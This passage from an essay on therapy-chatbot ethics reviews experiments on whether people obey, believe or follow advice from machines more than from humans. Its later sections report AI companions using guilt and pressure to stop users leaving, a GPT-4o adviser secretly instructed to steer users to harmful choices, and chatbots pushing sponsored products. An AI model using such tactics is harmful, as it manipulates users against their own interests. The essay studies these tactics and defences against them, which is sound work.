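The size of the gap is uncertain. Only one woman played the coach in each study, and in the first study she was one of the researchers, so part of the effect might be due to the particular woman. The researchers also excluded seven civilians who had not finished within an hour. Some of them may have been among the most compliant participants, and it is unclear which coaches they had. Several participants complained that the coach's feedback did not help them learn, and they may have forgiven this more readily in a person. These problems do not make it likely that the true result is the reverse.

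In the first study, half of the coaches were in the room and half appeared by live video. People continued for an average of 15.6 minutes when the coach was in the room and 11.7 minutes when it was on video. The effect was weak, and became statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for how long each person had practised beforehand. If the effect is real, it would be another small disadvantage for chatbots, because they are never physically present.

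Haring and colleagues point out that people still complied with robots, though less than with humans. Only two of the 40 civilians with robot coaches ignored every request, and the average participant gave a robot nine or ten minutes that they had wanted to spend on something else. A patient who keeps typing to a chatbot for ten minutes after she meant to go to bed may have a complaint against it, even if a human could have kept her up longer.

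### Orders to do something wrong

Some experiments have found no difference in compliance between a machine and a person. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, used a design closer to Milgram's original. A professor instructed 20 participants, and a robot instructed another 20, to give electric shocks to a person in the next room, who was really an actor and received none.

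According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the shock machine had only ten buttons because current rules do not allow researchers to simulate shocks above 150 volts. Of the 20 people instructed by a professor, 18 pressed all ten buttons, as did 18 of the 20 instructed by a robot. The two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

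This is worrying evidence about how far people will go for a robot, but we can learn little from it about whether they would go further for a robot than for a professor. With only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of fifteen percentage points in either direction. And since nearly everyone obeyed the professor, obedience to the robot could hardly have been higher.

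In an experiment by Schneeberger and colleagues (2019), either a person on a video call or a virtual character on a screen asked participants to do up to 18 increasingly embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse or putting a condom on a banana. About 45% of participants completed all 18 tasks with either instructor, and the two groups reported similar levels of stress and shame. A character on a screen is closer to a therapy chatbot than a robot is, so this is better evidence than most that a program can get as much compliance as a person, though not that it can get more.

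*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) describes four experiments with a total of 1,701 people. Participants received unethical workplace instructions from a supervisor described as either a human or an AI, and they were consistently less willing to follow the AI. The last experiment involved real money, which makes it less likely that people were only claiming to have scruples. If patients behaved like these participants, they would be less likely to do something plainly wrong when a chatbot told them to than when a therapist did.

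| Experiment | What people had to do | Compliance with a human | Compliance with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues; Geiskkovitch and colleagues | Rename files for 80 minutes | 86% | 38% to 50%, depending on the machine |
| SWPS University | Carry on with a tedious task | 75% | 63% |
| Haring and colleagues, civilians | Practise after asking to stop | 21.5 minutes | 9.6 to 9.8 minutes |
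| Haring and colleagues, cadets | Practise after asking to stop | 27.6 minutes | 7.8 to 11.4 minutes |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Give ten supposed electric shocks | 90% | 90% |
| Schneeberger and colleagues | Complete 18 embarrassing tasks | About 45% | About 45% |

The premise looks false for obeying orders. None of these experiments found more obedience to the machine than to the person. They all took place in or around a research project, where participants may have felt that they were really obeying the scientists. That probably increased obedience to the machines, since few people would rename 5,000 files for a robot that approached them in the street.

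Studies of whether people obey orders may also be a poor guide to therapy chatbots, because therapists rarely give patients orders and most chatbots are built to sound like a helpful companion. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a robot try to change people's answers in memory and attention tasks. The robot was more persuasive when it acted as a fellow participant than when it acted as a boss who controlled their rewards and penalties. A machine could therefore be persuasive as an adviser even if people resist its orders.

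### Changing people's minds

Language models do better when the aim is to persuade. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take an online quiz while a persuader tried to influence their answers by exchanging messages with them. The persuader was either another participant, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and for a wrong one on others.

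People chose the answer being argued for 68% of the time when the persuader was a model and 60% of the time when it was a human. The gap was 4 points when that answer was right (89% to 85%) and 11 points when it was wrong (46% to 35%). The gap on wrong answers matters more for the ethical worry, because people who followed bad advice were worse off for it.

This is the best evidence in favour of the premise. It compared a language model communicating by text, as most therapy chatbots do, with people who were trying hard. But those people were members of the public who had signed up for an online study, not experts or therapists. Someone with years of practice in talking to reluctant patients might have done better than 60%. The decisions were also trivial. A person can change her answer to a quiz question without much thought, but Nora has taken her antidepressant for two years and knows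 what the side effects are like.

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, language models and humans differed in persuasiveness by 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The studies varied a good deal, so the models probably did better in some situations and humans in others. Still, the average rules out a large general advantage for the models being tested at the time.

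One of those situations may be when the model knows something about the person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), people debated social and political questions online with either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as age, education and political leaning, it was more persuasive than human debaters. Without that information, it was about as persuasive as they were. Human debaters who received the same information were not much more persuasive for having it. A patient who has talked to a chatbot every night for months has told it far more than her age and politics, though a therapist who had seen her for as long would also know a lot about her.

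A language model can therefore probably match an ordinary person at changing opinions, and sometimes do better. Developers have since replaced all of these models with more capable ones, so the average may have shifted in the machines' favour. But people don't always act on a changed opinion. Nora could finish a conversation convinced that she should stop taking her tablets and still take one the next morning out of habit.

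### The same advice under two labels

The argument that greater compliance endangers autonomy began with the premise that patients follow advice more often from a chatbot than from a human therapist, even when the advice is the same. To test this, a researcher has to keep the advice constant and change only who seems to be giving it.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people across two experiments read the same answers to patients' medical questions. The researchers told some of them that the answers came from a doctor, others that they came from an AI, and others that they came from a doctor using an AI's help. People who believed an AI was involved, even alongside a doctor, rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it.

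This finding is almost the opposite of the premise. The study's main weakness is that participants judged advice given to somebody else and only said whether they would follow it. Someone who has a rash at midnight and no doctor to call may be less particular about advice than someone filling in a questionnaire.

People respond differently when they do not know who wrote the advice. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 300 people read answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online health platform and the rest by a language model. The participants could not reliably tell which were which. They found the model's accurate answers more trustworthy and complete than the doctors', and they rated its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors'. They also said they would be likely to follow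 the inaccurate answers.

The two results are compatible. The wording of a language model's advice seems to make people more inclined to accept it, while knowing that it came from a machine makes them less inclined. A patient who uses a chatbot normally encounters both influences at once, and neither experiment shows which has the greater effect on what she does. The result about knowing the source bears on the premise as stated, because it concerns identical advice, but the result about wording may matter more in practice, because chatbots and therapists write differently.

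*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib et al., 2024) measured behaviour rather than intentions. Participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could lie for money without anyone knowing. Some first read advice that encouraged lying, written by either a person or a language model. Both versions made participants more dishonest, to about the same degree, even when they knew the source. Advice that encouraged honesty had little effect from either source. People may not care much where advice comes from when it encourages something they already want, as it did for Nora, who already wanted to stop her tablets.

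The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested how often people act on a chatbot's personal advice. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had received advice said they had followed it. By then their well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted with the model about their hobbies.

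Three-quarters is a high figure, and the decisions mattered to the people making them. But nobody in the study talked to a human adviser, so the study cannot establish whether they would have followed a friend's or counsellor's advice more or less often. The figure also relies on self-reports, and some of the advice may have been easy to follow or close to what people already planned to do. An ethicist can cite this study as evidence that people often act on chatbots' advice, but not that they follow it more often than human advice.

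### Exercises and treatment

Doctors usually call it "adherence" when a patient keeps up a course of treatment. Unlike the other kinds of compliance, adherence requires a patient to comply repeatedly, often after the novelty has worn off and with nobody watching.

Machines can help people follow their treatment when the alternative is no help. *Using Robots at Home to Support Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* describes a pilot trial in which some patients had a robot at home to help them manage this lung disease. Electronic records showed that they used their long-acting inhalers more regularly than patients without a robot, and they reported doing more of their rehabilitation exercises. They did not spend significantly fewer days in hospital.

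Similarly, *Socially assistive robotics for post-stroke rehabilitation* found that stroke patients kept to their exercise routine much better with a robot than without a robot or any prompting. It acknowledges that the robot's novelty had an engaging effect. Neither study compared the robot with a nurse who phoned every evening, so both are evidence that reminders and company help, but not that they help more when they come from a machine.

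*Technical Feasibility of Supervision of Stretching Exercises by a Humanoid Robot Coach* reports on a trial that randomly assigned back-pain patients to do stretching exercises in a hospital under either a robot called Poppy or physiotherapists. Attendance at the robot's sessions fell over the three weeks, and two patients refused to continue after the first session. Patients in the robot group were less satisfied with their supervision, though their clinical results did not differ from the other group's. The researchers concluded that the system was not ready for use in rehabilitation. The trial tested only one rather limited robot, and a better one might have held people's interest for longer.

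Evidence from mental health care points the same way. Fiske and colleagues mention research which found that people adhered less well to online programmes for depression and anxiety when no human therapist was involved. Some patients who used such programmes for insomnia also said they missed having a therapist. Fiske and colleagues raise this when discussing what machines may be unable to provide, but it also bears on their claim about compliance. If patients generally complied more readily with machines than with people, one would expect removing the therapist to improve adherence, or at least not to reduce it.

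The limited evidence therefore suggests that people are more likely to complete treatment with human supervision than with a machine, and more likely with a machine than with no support. The comparison with no support is often the relevant one for people who use therapy chatbots because they have no therapist. A chatbot that reminds someone to do her breathing exercises may well get her to do more of them than she would alone, and she presumably downloaded it for that help.

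None of these studies compared how often mental health patients follow the same advice from a chatbot and from a therapist. The obedience experiments used volunteers who were mostly young and presumably well, the persuasion studies used people with no particular need of help, and the robot used with patients who had back problems could not hold a conversation. Someone who is depressed or has nobody else to talk to might respond differently from a cadet looking at radar images. Fiske and colleagues could still be right about such patients, but it would take a trial with those patients to show it.

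## Why people yield to chatbots and whether knowing it is a machine protects them

Many people do what a chatbot suggests, though they might do the same for a person. Whether this is coercion or manipulation depends largely on why they comply. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some better supported than others.

### Better reasons, or just more of them

The most innocent explanation for why people yield to chatbots is that chatbots give them good reasons, since a patient who acts on sound reasons is using her own judgement. Scholich and colleagues did find that chatbots write at length.

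*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether giving reasons for advice makes a difference. In May 2023, the researchers asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Each person first read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The table shows how many people then thought it right to push.

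| Advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect, but the arguments added no detectable effect, whichever source people thought they came from. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma are glad of any way out. That might apply to Nora if she was torn about her tablets. It is understandable to want relief from a hard decision, but that relief is not a reason to think the advice is right.

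The bridge dilemma is an unusual test, however, because it has no agreed answer and nothing was at stake, so people had little to gain from studying the argument. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Landes and colleagues varied the quality of the justifications in an AI's moral advice and found that people rarely adopted badly justified advice. Both results could be right if people reject visibly poor arguments but do not notice when advice comes without one.

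Patients also have to be able to check a reason before it can protect them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. In other studies it cites, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone. Nora can easily check whether a chatbot has remembered her side effects correctly, but not whether it is right about her risk of relapse.

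### Less fear of being judged

Some people may follow a chatbot's advice because, as Herbener and colleagues noted, they are often more frank with a computer than with a person. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users who had found a chatbot empathetic. Most did not believe it cared about them, but they still told it more than they otherwise would have because it seemed to understand their situation and was useful.

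As with the clinic's drinkers, this respects a patient's reasoning if shame was all that held her back. It also lets the advice fit her circumstances. But the same confession gives a company material for influencing her, and its chatbot could use what she is ashamed of to flatter or frighten her. The evidence is also indirect, because people who confide in a program do not necessarily follow its advice.

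### Less suspicion of a motive

People may also lower their guard because a program seems to have nothing to gain. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes a study in which 302 people considered giving an AI the role of either making moral decisions or ensuring that moral rules were followed. When asked for their views, 35% of those considering the rule-keeping role mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% for the decision-making role. The participants were judging whether to accept an AI in a role, not taking its advice, but their answers show that the idea of a disinterested machine comes readily to mind.

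A chatbot has no financial or personal interests of its own, but the company behind it wants revenue. A patient who thinks "it's only a program" is therefore partly correct, but may have overlooked the company's motive. A hidden sponsor can exploit that oversight.

### The assumption that machines are objective

Someone can believe that a chatbot has no motive and still think it biased or ignorant. Believing that machines are objective goes further, because it suggests that the answer itself is free of error or opinion. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that when an AI gave reasons for its moral judgements, people tended to see it as unbiased, purely cognitive and "ethically literate". The paper raises the concern that this leads people to set aside their own emotional and cultural ways of judging.

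Whether that is a loss depends on the question. If Nora wants to know how quickly her drug leaves the body, her feelings can't tell her, and she is right to prefer a reliable source. But how much discomfort she should accept to stay well depends partly on what she values, and no program can decide that objectively for her. If a chatbot answers both questions in the same even tone, she can easily miss the difference.

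### Fluency and apparent authority

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite work suggesting that people's trust in chatbots depends less on accuracy than on fluent language, perceived authority and human-like presentation. This would help explain why people trusted inaccurate medical answers in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues.

People can agree with a fluent chatbot without seeing it as a moral authority. In the bridge experiment, people who followed the advice rated ChatGPT as less of a moral authority than the "moral advisor", but found its advice more plausible, even though the wording was identical.

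People reasonably learn to treat fluent speech as a sign of knowledge, because someone who can talk clearly and in detail about antidepressants has usually studied them. But a language model can write just as clearly about a drug interaction that does not exist, so a patient who relies on fluency, as she does with human advisers, can be misled without any warning.

### Attachment and loneliness

A lonely patient might follow a chatbot's advice because she is fond of the chatbot or afraid of losing it. People reasonably give weight to advice from friends who know them and wish them well, so affection does not always spoil judgement. It becomes a weakness when the other party uses it to achieve something that the advice alone would not have.

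Much of the relevant evidence comes from companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. Many users say goodbye before they close such an app, which signals that they are about to leave. To study how the apps respond, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model pose as a user of six popular apps. In 200 conversations with each app, the model exchanged four messages and then said goodbye. Five of the apps used guilt, pressure or some other emotional tactic to keep the user there in an average of 37% of their replies to the goodbye, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, whose maker is a public benefit corporation focused on well-being, never did so in its 200 conversations.

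The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In the main experiment, they had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and choose one of three farewell messages to send. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five messages modelled on the apps' replies, and participants could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Effect on time (standard deviations) |
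|---|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | – |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 1.02 |
| Pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 0.38 |

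All five messages kept people chatting longer than the polite goodbye did. The last, which is closest to "I will be lonely if you go", had the smallest effect. The hint worked by making people curious, and several of the other messages made people angry enough to write back. Guilt did not explain the extra time, and neither did enjoyment, which counts against the defence that users were simply having fun.

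The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of these users had repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% answered politely, and a few reassured Jessie or offered to come back later. The apps use curiosity and good manners, which people don't normally consider weaknesses, to undermine a decision the user has just announced. A developer therefore cannot defend the apps' messages as ordinary conversation.

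The experiment provides limited evidence about attachment. The participants were paid to take part and had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A pop-up had told them to say goodbye, so some may not have particularly wanted to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, but neither is comparable to months of nightly use. De Freitas and colleagues thought that guilt might need a closer relationship to be effective. They did not compare lonely people with others. Staying for another minute is also a much smaller concession than giving up a medicine.

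### Neutral and manipulative advisers

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied decisions, which are closer to Nora's situation. In the study, 233 adults from a Chinese social network and a British research platform each considered three invented problems. Half of them considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication. The rest considered emotional difficulties: low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. Each problem had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. For the emotional problems, the best option was to take constructive steps and seek support, while the others amounted to withdrawing, venting or blaming oneself.

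Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with an AI adviser and rated them again. The researchers assigned each person one of three advisers, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- A neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user's interests.
- A manipulative adviser had a hidden target. Its instructions promised it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one.
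- A third adviser had the same hidden target and a list of established tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

| Share of decisions | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
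| Emotional problems: moved towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

With a manipulative adviser, an extra 29 to 33 decisions in every hundred moved to a harmful option. Measured by Cohen's *h*, the standard measure for comparing proportions, the differences were 0.64 to 0.68, which most researchers would call medium to large. The neutral adviser also influenced people, moving more than a quarter of decisions towards the best option. People who are willing to change their minds after talking to a chatbot can therefore benefit or be harmed, depending on what the chatbot is for.

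Giving the adviser a list of tactics made little difference to what people chose. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim alone is enough to do harm, but the adviser without the list was also told to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities. The tactics used by the adviser with the list were mostly pleasant. In the emotional problems, 46% of its messages associated the harmful option with good feelings and only 5% used guilt.

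The researchers suggest that people did worse on purchases because they regard machines as objective about money. The table supports this only weakly. Even with the neutral adviser, people moved to harmful options more often for purchases than for emotional problems, and manipulation increased these moves by about the same amount in both cases. The purchases may just have been harder to judge.

Some of the harmful moves were also less serious than they sound, because the count included people who switched from one harmful option to another. The situations were hypothetical, and participants gave ratings but did not have to buy anything or speak to an angry friend. The main comparison treated each person's three decisions as coming from three different people, although a second analysis that allowed for this still found a clear effect. The experiment had no human adviser, so we can't tell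 whether a salesman with the same hidden target would have swayed people more or less than GPT-4o did.

### What a label changes

Everyone in both experiments knew they were talking to an AI, so knowing this does not make people immune to manipulation. The results do not show how much it helps, because neither experiment included people who thought they were talking to a human.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. A third of the participants saw a label saying that an expert AI had written it, a third saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Support for the policies rose by an average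 of 9.7 points out of 100. The rise with the AI label was almost the same as with no label, and about one point smaller than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance.

Few people had firm views on the policies, and reading a single message is not much like confiding in a chatbot. Older participants did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one. Other researchers have found bigger effects, including Reis and colleagues, who studied medical advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, and another in which a label lowered people's opinion of the source but not their willingness to use its advice. Labels therefore seem to lower people's opinion of a source more reliably than they reduce its influence. A label would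 add nothing for Nora, who already knew she was talking to a machine.

### Disclosing the motive

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether disclosing the motive helps as well. They had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". With the search page, which placed sponsored books near the top, 22% of people chose one. This rose to 27% with a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, and to 61% with a chatbot instructed to persuade people to choose them.

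Another group used the same persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned them beforehand that it would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. That was about six percentage points lower than with the unlabelled version, but the difference was not statistically significant, so disclosure may have helped a little or not at all. Even with the warning, people chose sponsored books about twice as often with the persuasive chatbot as with the neutral one.

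The experiment suggests that if the company told Nora about its commission on the online course, she might well buy the course anyway. That might not be a bad result, since an informed customer can still want an advertised product. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no worse than the others.

But some people changed their minds after learning about the persuasion. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and they chose again after the researchers had explained everything. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, from between 30% and 39%. It fell just as much among those who had seen the warning and the labels, so some of them had apparently not learned from the labels what they later thought important. Deciding whether to keep a free book is very different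 from deciding about treatment, and people might read a warning about a medicine more carefully.

### Noticing manipulation without resisting it

Few people spot manipulation as it happens, though spotting it might protect them even if disclosure in advance does little. Only 22% of those who talked to the persuasive bookseller without labels said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, between 8% and 29% of the people with a manipulative adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, and at least three-quarters called the adviser helpful. The researchers did not ask about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so.

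Noticing the steering does not always protect people from it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Werner and colleagues (2024) in which people recognised that an assistant was steering them towards a product but often chose it anyway. They also cite a study of manipulative website design by Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues (2021), whose title quotes a participant: "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it." Such cases do not prove that the steering worked, because someone may recognise a sales pitch and still want the product for her own reasons. The bookshop experiment is better evidence because it compared randomly assigned groups, and steering still had a large effect on the group that had been warned.

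Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried to help people resist a chatbot's tactics. They gave 150 Americans two tasks, planning a trip to Paris and preparing a presentation, with a chatbot that flattered them, claimed to have human experiences, favoured certain brands, slipped in topics they had not asked about and gave some harmful advice. Some participants saw a cartoon dog that barked when a separate program detected one of these tactics. The dog named the suspected tactic and suggested a question to think about, and participants could dismiss the message with a click.

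People without help followed 72% of the chatbot's steered recommendations, compared with 54% for people with the dog. Half of those without help chose a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those with the dog. Yet people with the dog were no better at flagging manipulative messages, and 80% of all participants flagged none. Explaining the tactics beforehand reduced compliance to about 60%, and making people write a reply to each warning reduced it to 63%, but with only 30 people in each group, these smaller reductions could be due to chance.

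People flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77% of the time. They flagged claims to human experience more often, 14% of the time, but still complied in 73% of cases. These figures don't show how much each tactic influenced people, because no group received the same recommendations without the tactics. Many of the suggestions that followed a compliment may have been good. The stakes were also low because participants didn't have to stay in the hotel.

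The result supports giving therapy chatbot patients short warnings at the moment of influence rather than a notice when they sign up. But such a warning also influences patients, and it worked without making people more aware of manipulation, so a clinic that used one would have to be as open about it as about the chatbot.

### Healthy volunteers and patients

None of these experiments set out to recruit patients. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness, to avoid distressing them, but this removed the people the ethical worry is mainly about. The other samples came from the general public and presumably included some people with depression or anxiety, but the researchers did not report their results separately.

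One hint that vulnerable people might fare worse is that, among people making purchases, those with lower self-esteem moved to harmful options more often. But the researchers examined nearly thirty personal characteristics for each type of problem, so one or two associations this strong would likely appear by chance. This one also did not appear for emotional problems. Patients might even be harder to sway in some respects. For example, someone too depressed to be curious might ignore a hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say.

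The healthy volunteers may not represent everyone who uses these programs. De Freitas and colleagues mention earlier research in which a small percentage of companion-app users told the chatbot about a mental health crisis, and its reply was often inadequate or potentially harmful.

### An experiment that could separate good advice from exploited weakness

To find out whether patients yield to a chatbot's reasons or to something else, researchers would need to vary both the source and the quality of the advice. Existing studies have done parts of this. Krügel and colleagues gave identical advice under two names. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) gave students four sound and four flawed suggestions from an AI and had them decide which to adopt. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) varied an AI adviser's recommendation separately from the values it gave as justification.

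A sleep clinic could combine these ideas by randomly assigning patients with insomnia to a therapist or a chatbot, with both sending the same messages word for word. Half of each group would receive sound advice, to get up at the same time every day for a fortnight. The other half would receive unsound but harmless advice, to sleep with their heads pointing north on the grounds that the Earth's magnetic field steadies the brain. The clinic would use a sleep tracker or photographs of the bed to check what patients did, rather than only ask what they intended to do.

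Moving a bed once is easier than getting up early every Sunday, so it would be unfair to compare how many people follow each piece of advice. But the difference in effort is the same whether the therapist or the chatbot gives the advice, so the useful comparison is whether the gap between the share who follow sound advice and the share who follow unsound advice is smaller for the chatbot. The table gives one invented result for the therapist and three possible results for the chatbot.

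| | Therapist | Chatbot, result A | Chatbot, result B | Chatbot, result C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow sound advice | 60% | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Follow unsound advice | 20% | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Gap | 40 points | 55 points | 40 points | 15 points |

In result A, patients follow the chatbot more than the therapist only when the advice is good, which would be reassuring. Result B is ambiguous. Patients follow both good and bad advice more readily from the chatbot, perhaps because they feel less ashamed with it or because they trust it too much. In result C, they follow the chatbot's good advice no more than the therapist's but its bad advice much more, so something other than the quality of the advice is influencing them. Patients might also follow bad advice more often from the therapist than from the chatbot, because they may be more inclined to humour a qualified person than a program.

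If about half of patients follow the advice, the clinic would need roughly 350 in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the two gaps. It would need fewer if it gave each patient several pieces of advice, some sound and some not.

If the gap were smaller for the chatbot, the clinic could look for the cause by removing the friendly remarks or stating who pays for the program. It could also give a foolish reason for the sound advice. If just as many patients still got up on time, they would be following the recommendation and not the reasoning. Afterwards, the clinic should tell every patient which advice was unsound and ask how they feel about having followed it, since Blumenthal-Barby counts a person's own attitude to an influence as part of the test.

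Patients would have to agree beforehand to receive some advice that might not work, and knowing this could make them more sceptical than usual. The clinic would also have to leave out anyone in crisis and could test only harmless advice, so even a clear result might not predict what someone in Nora's position would do.
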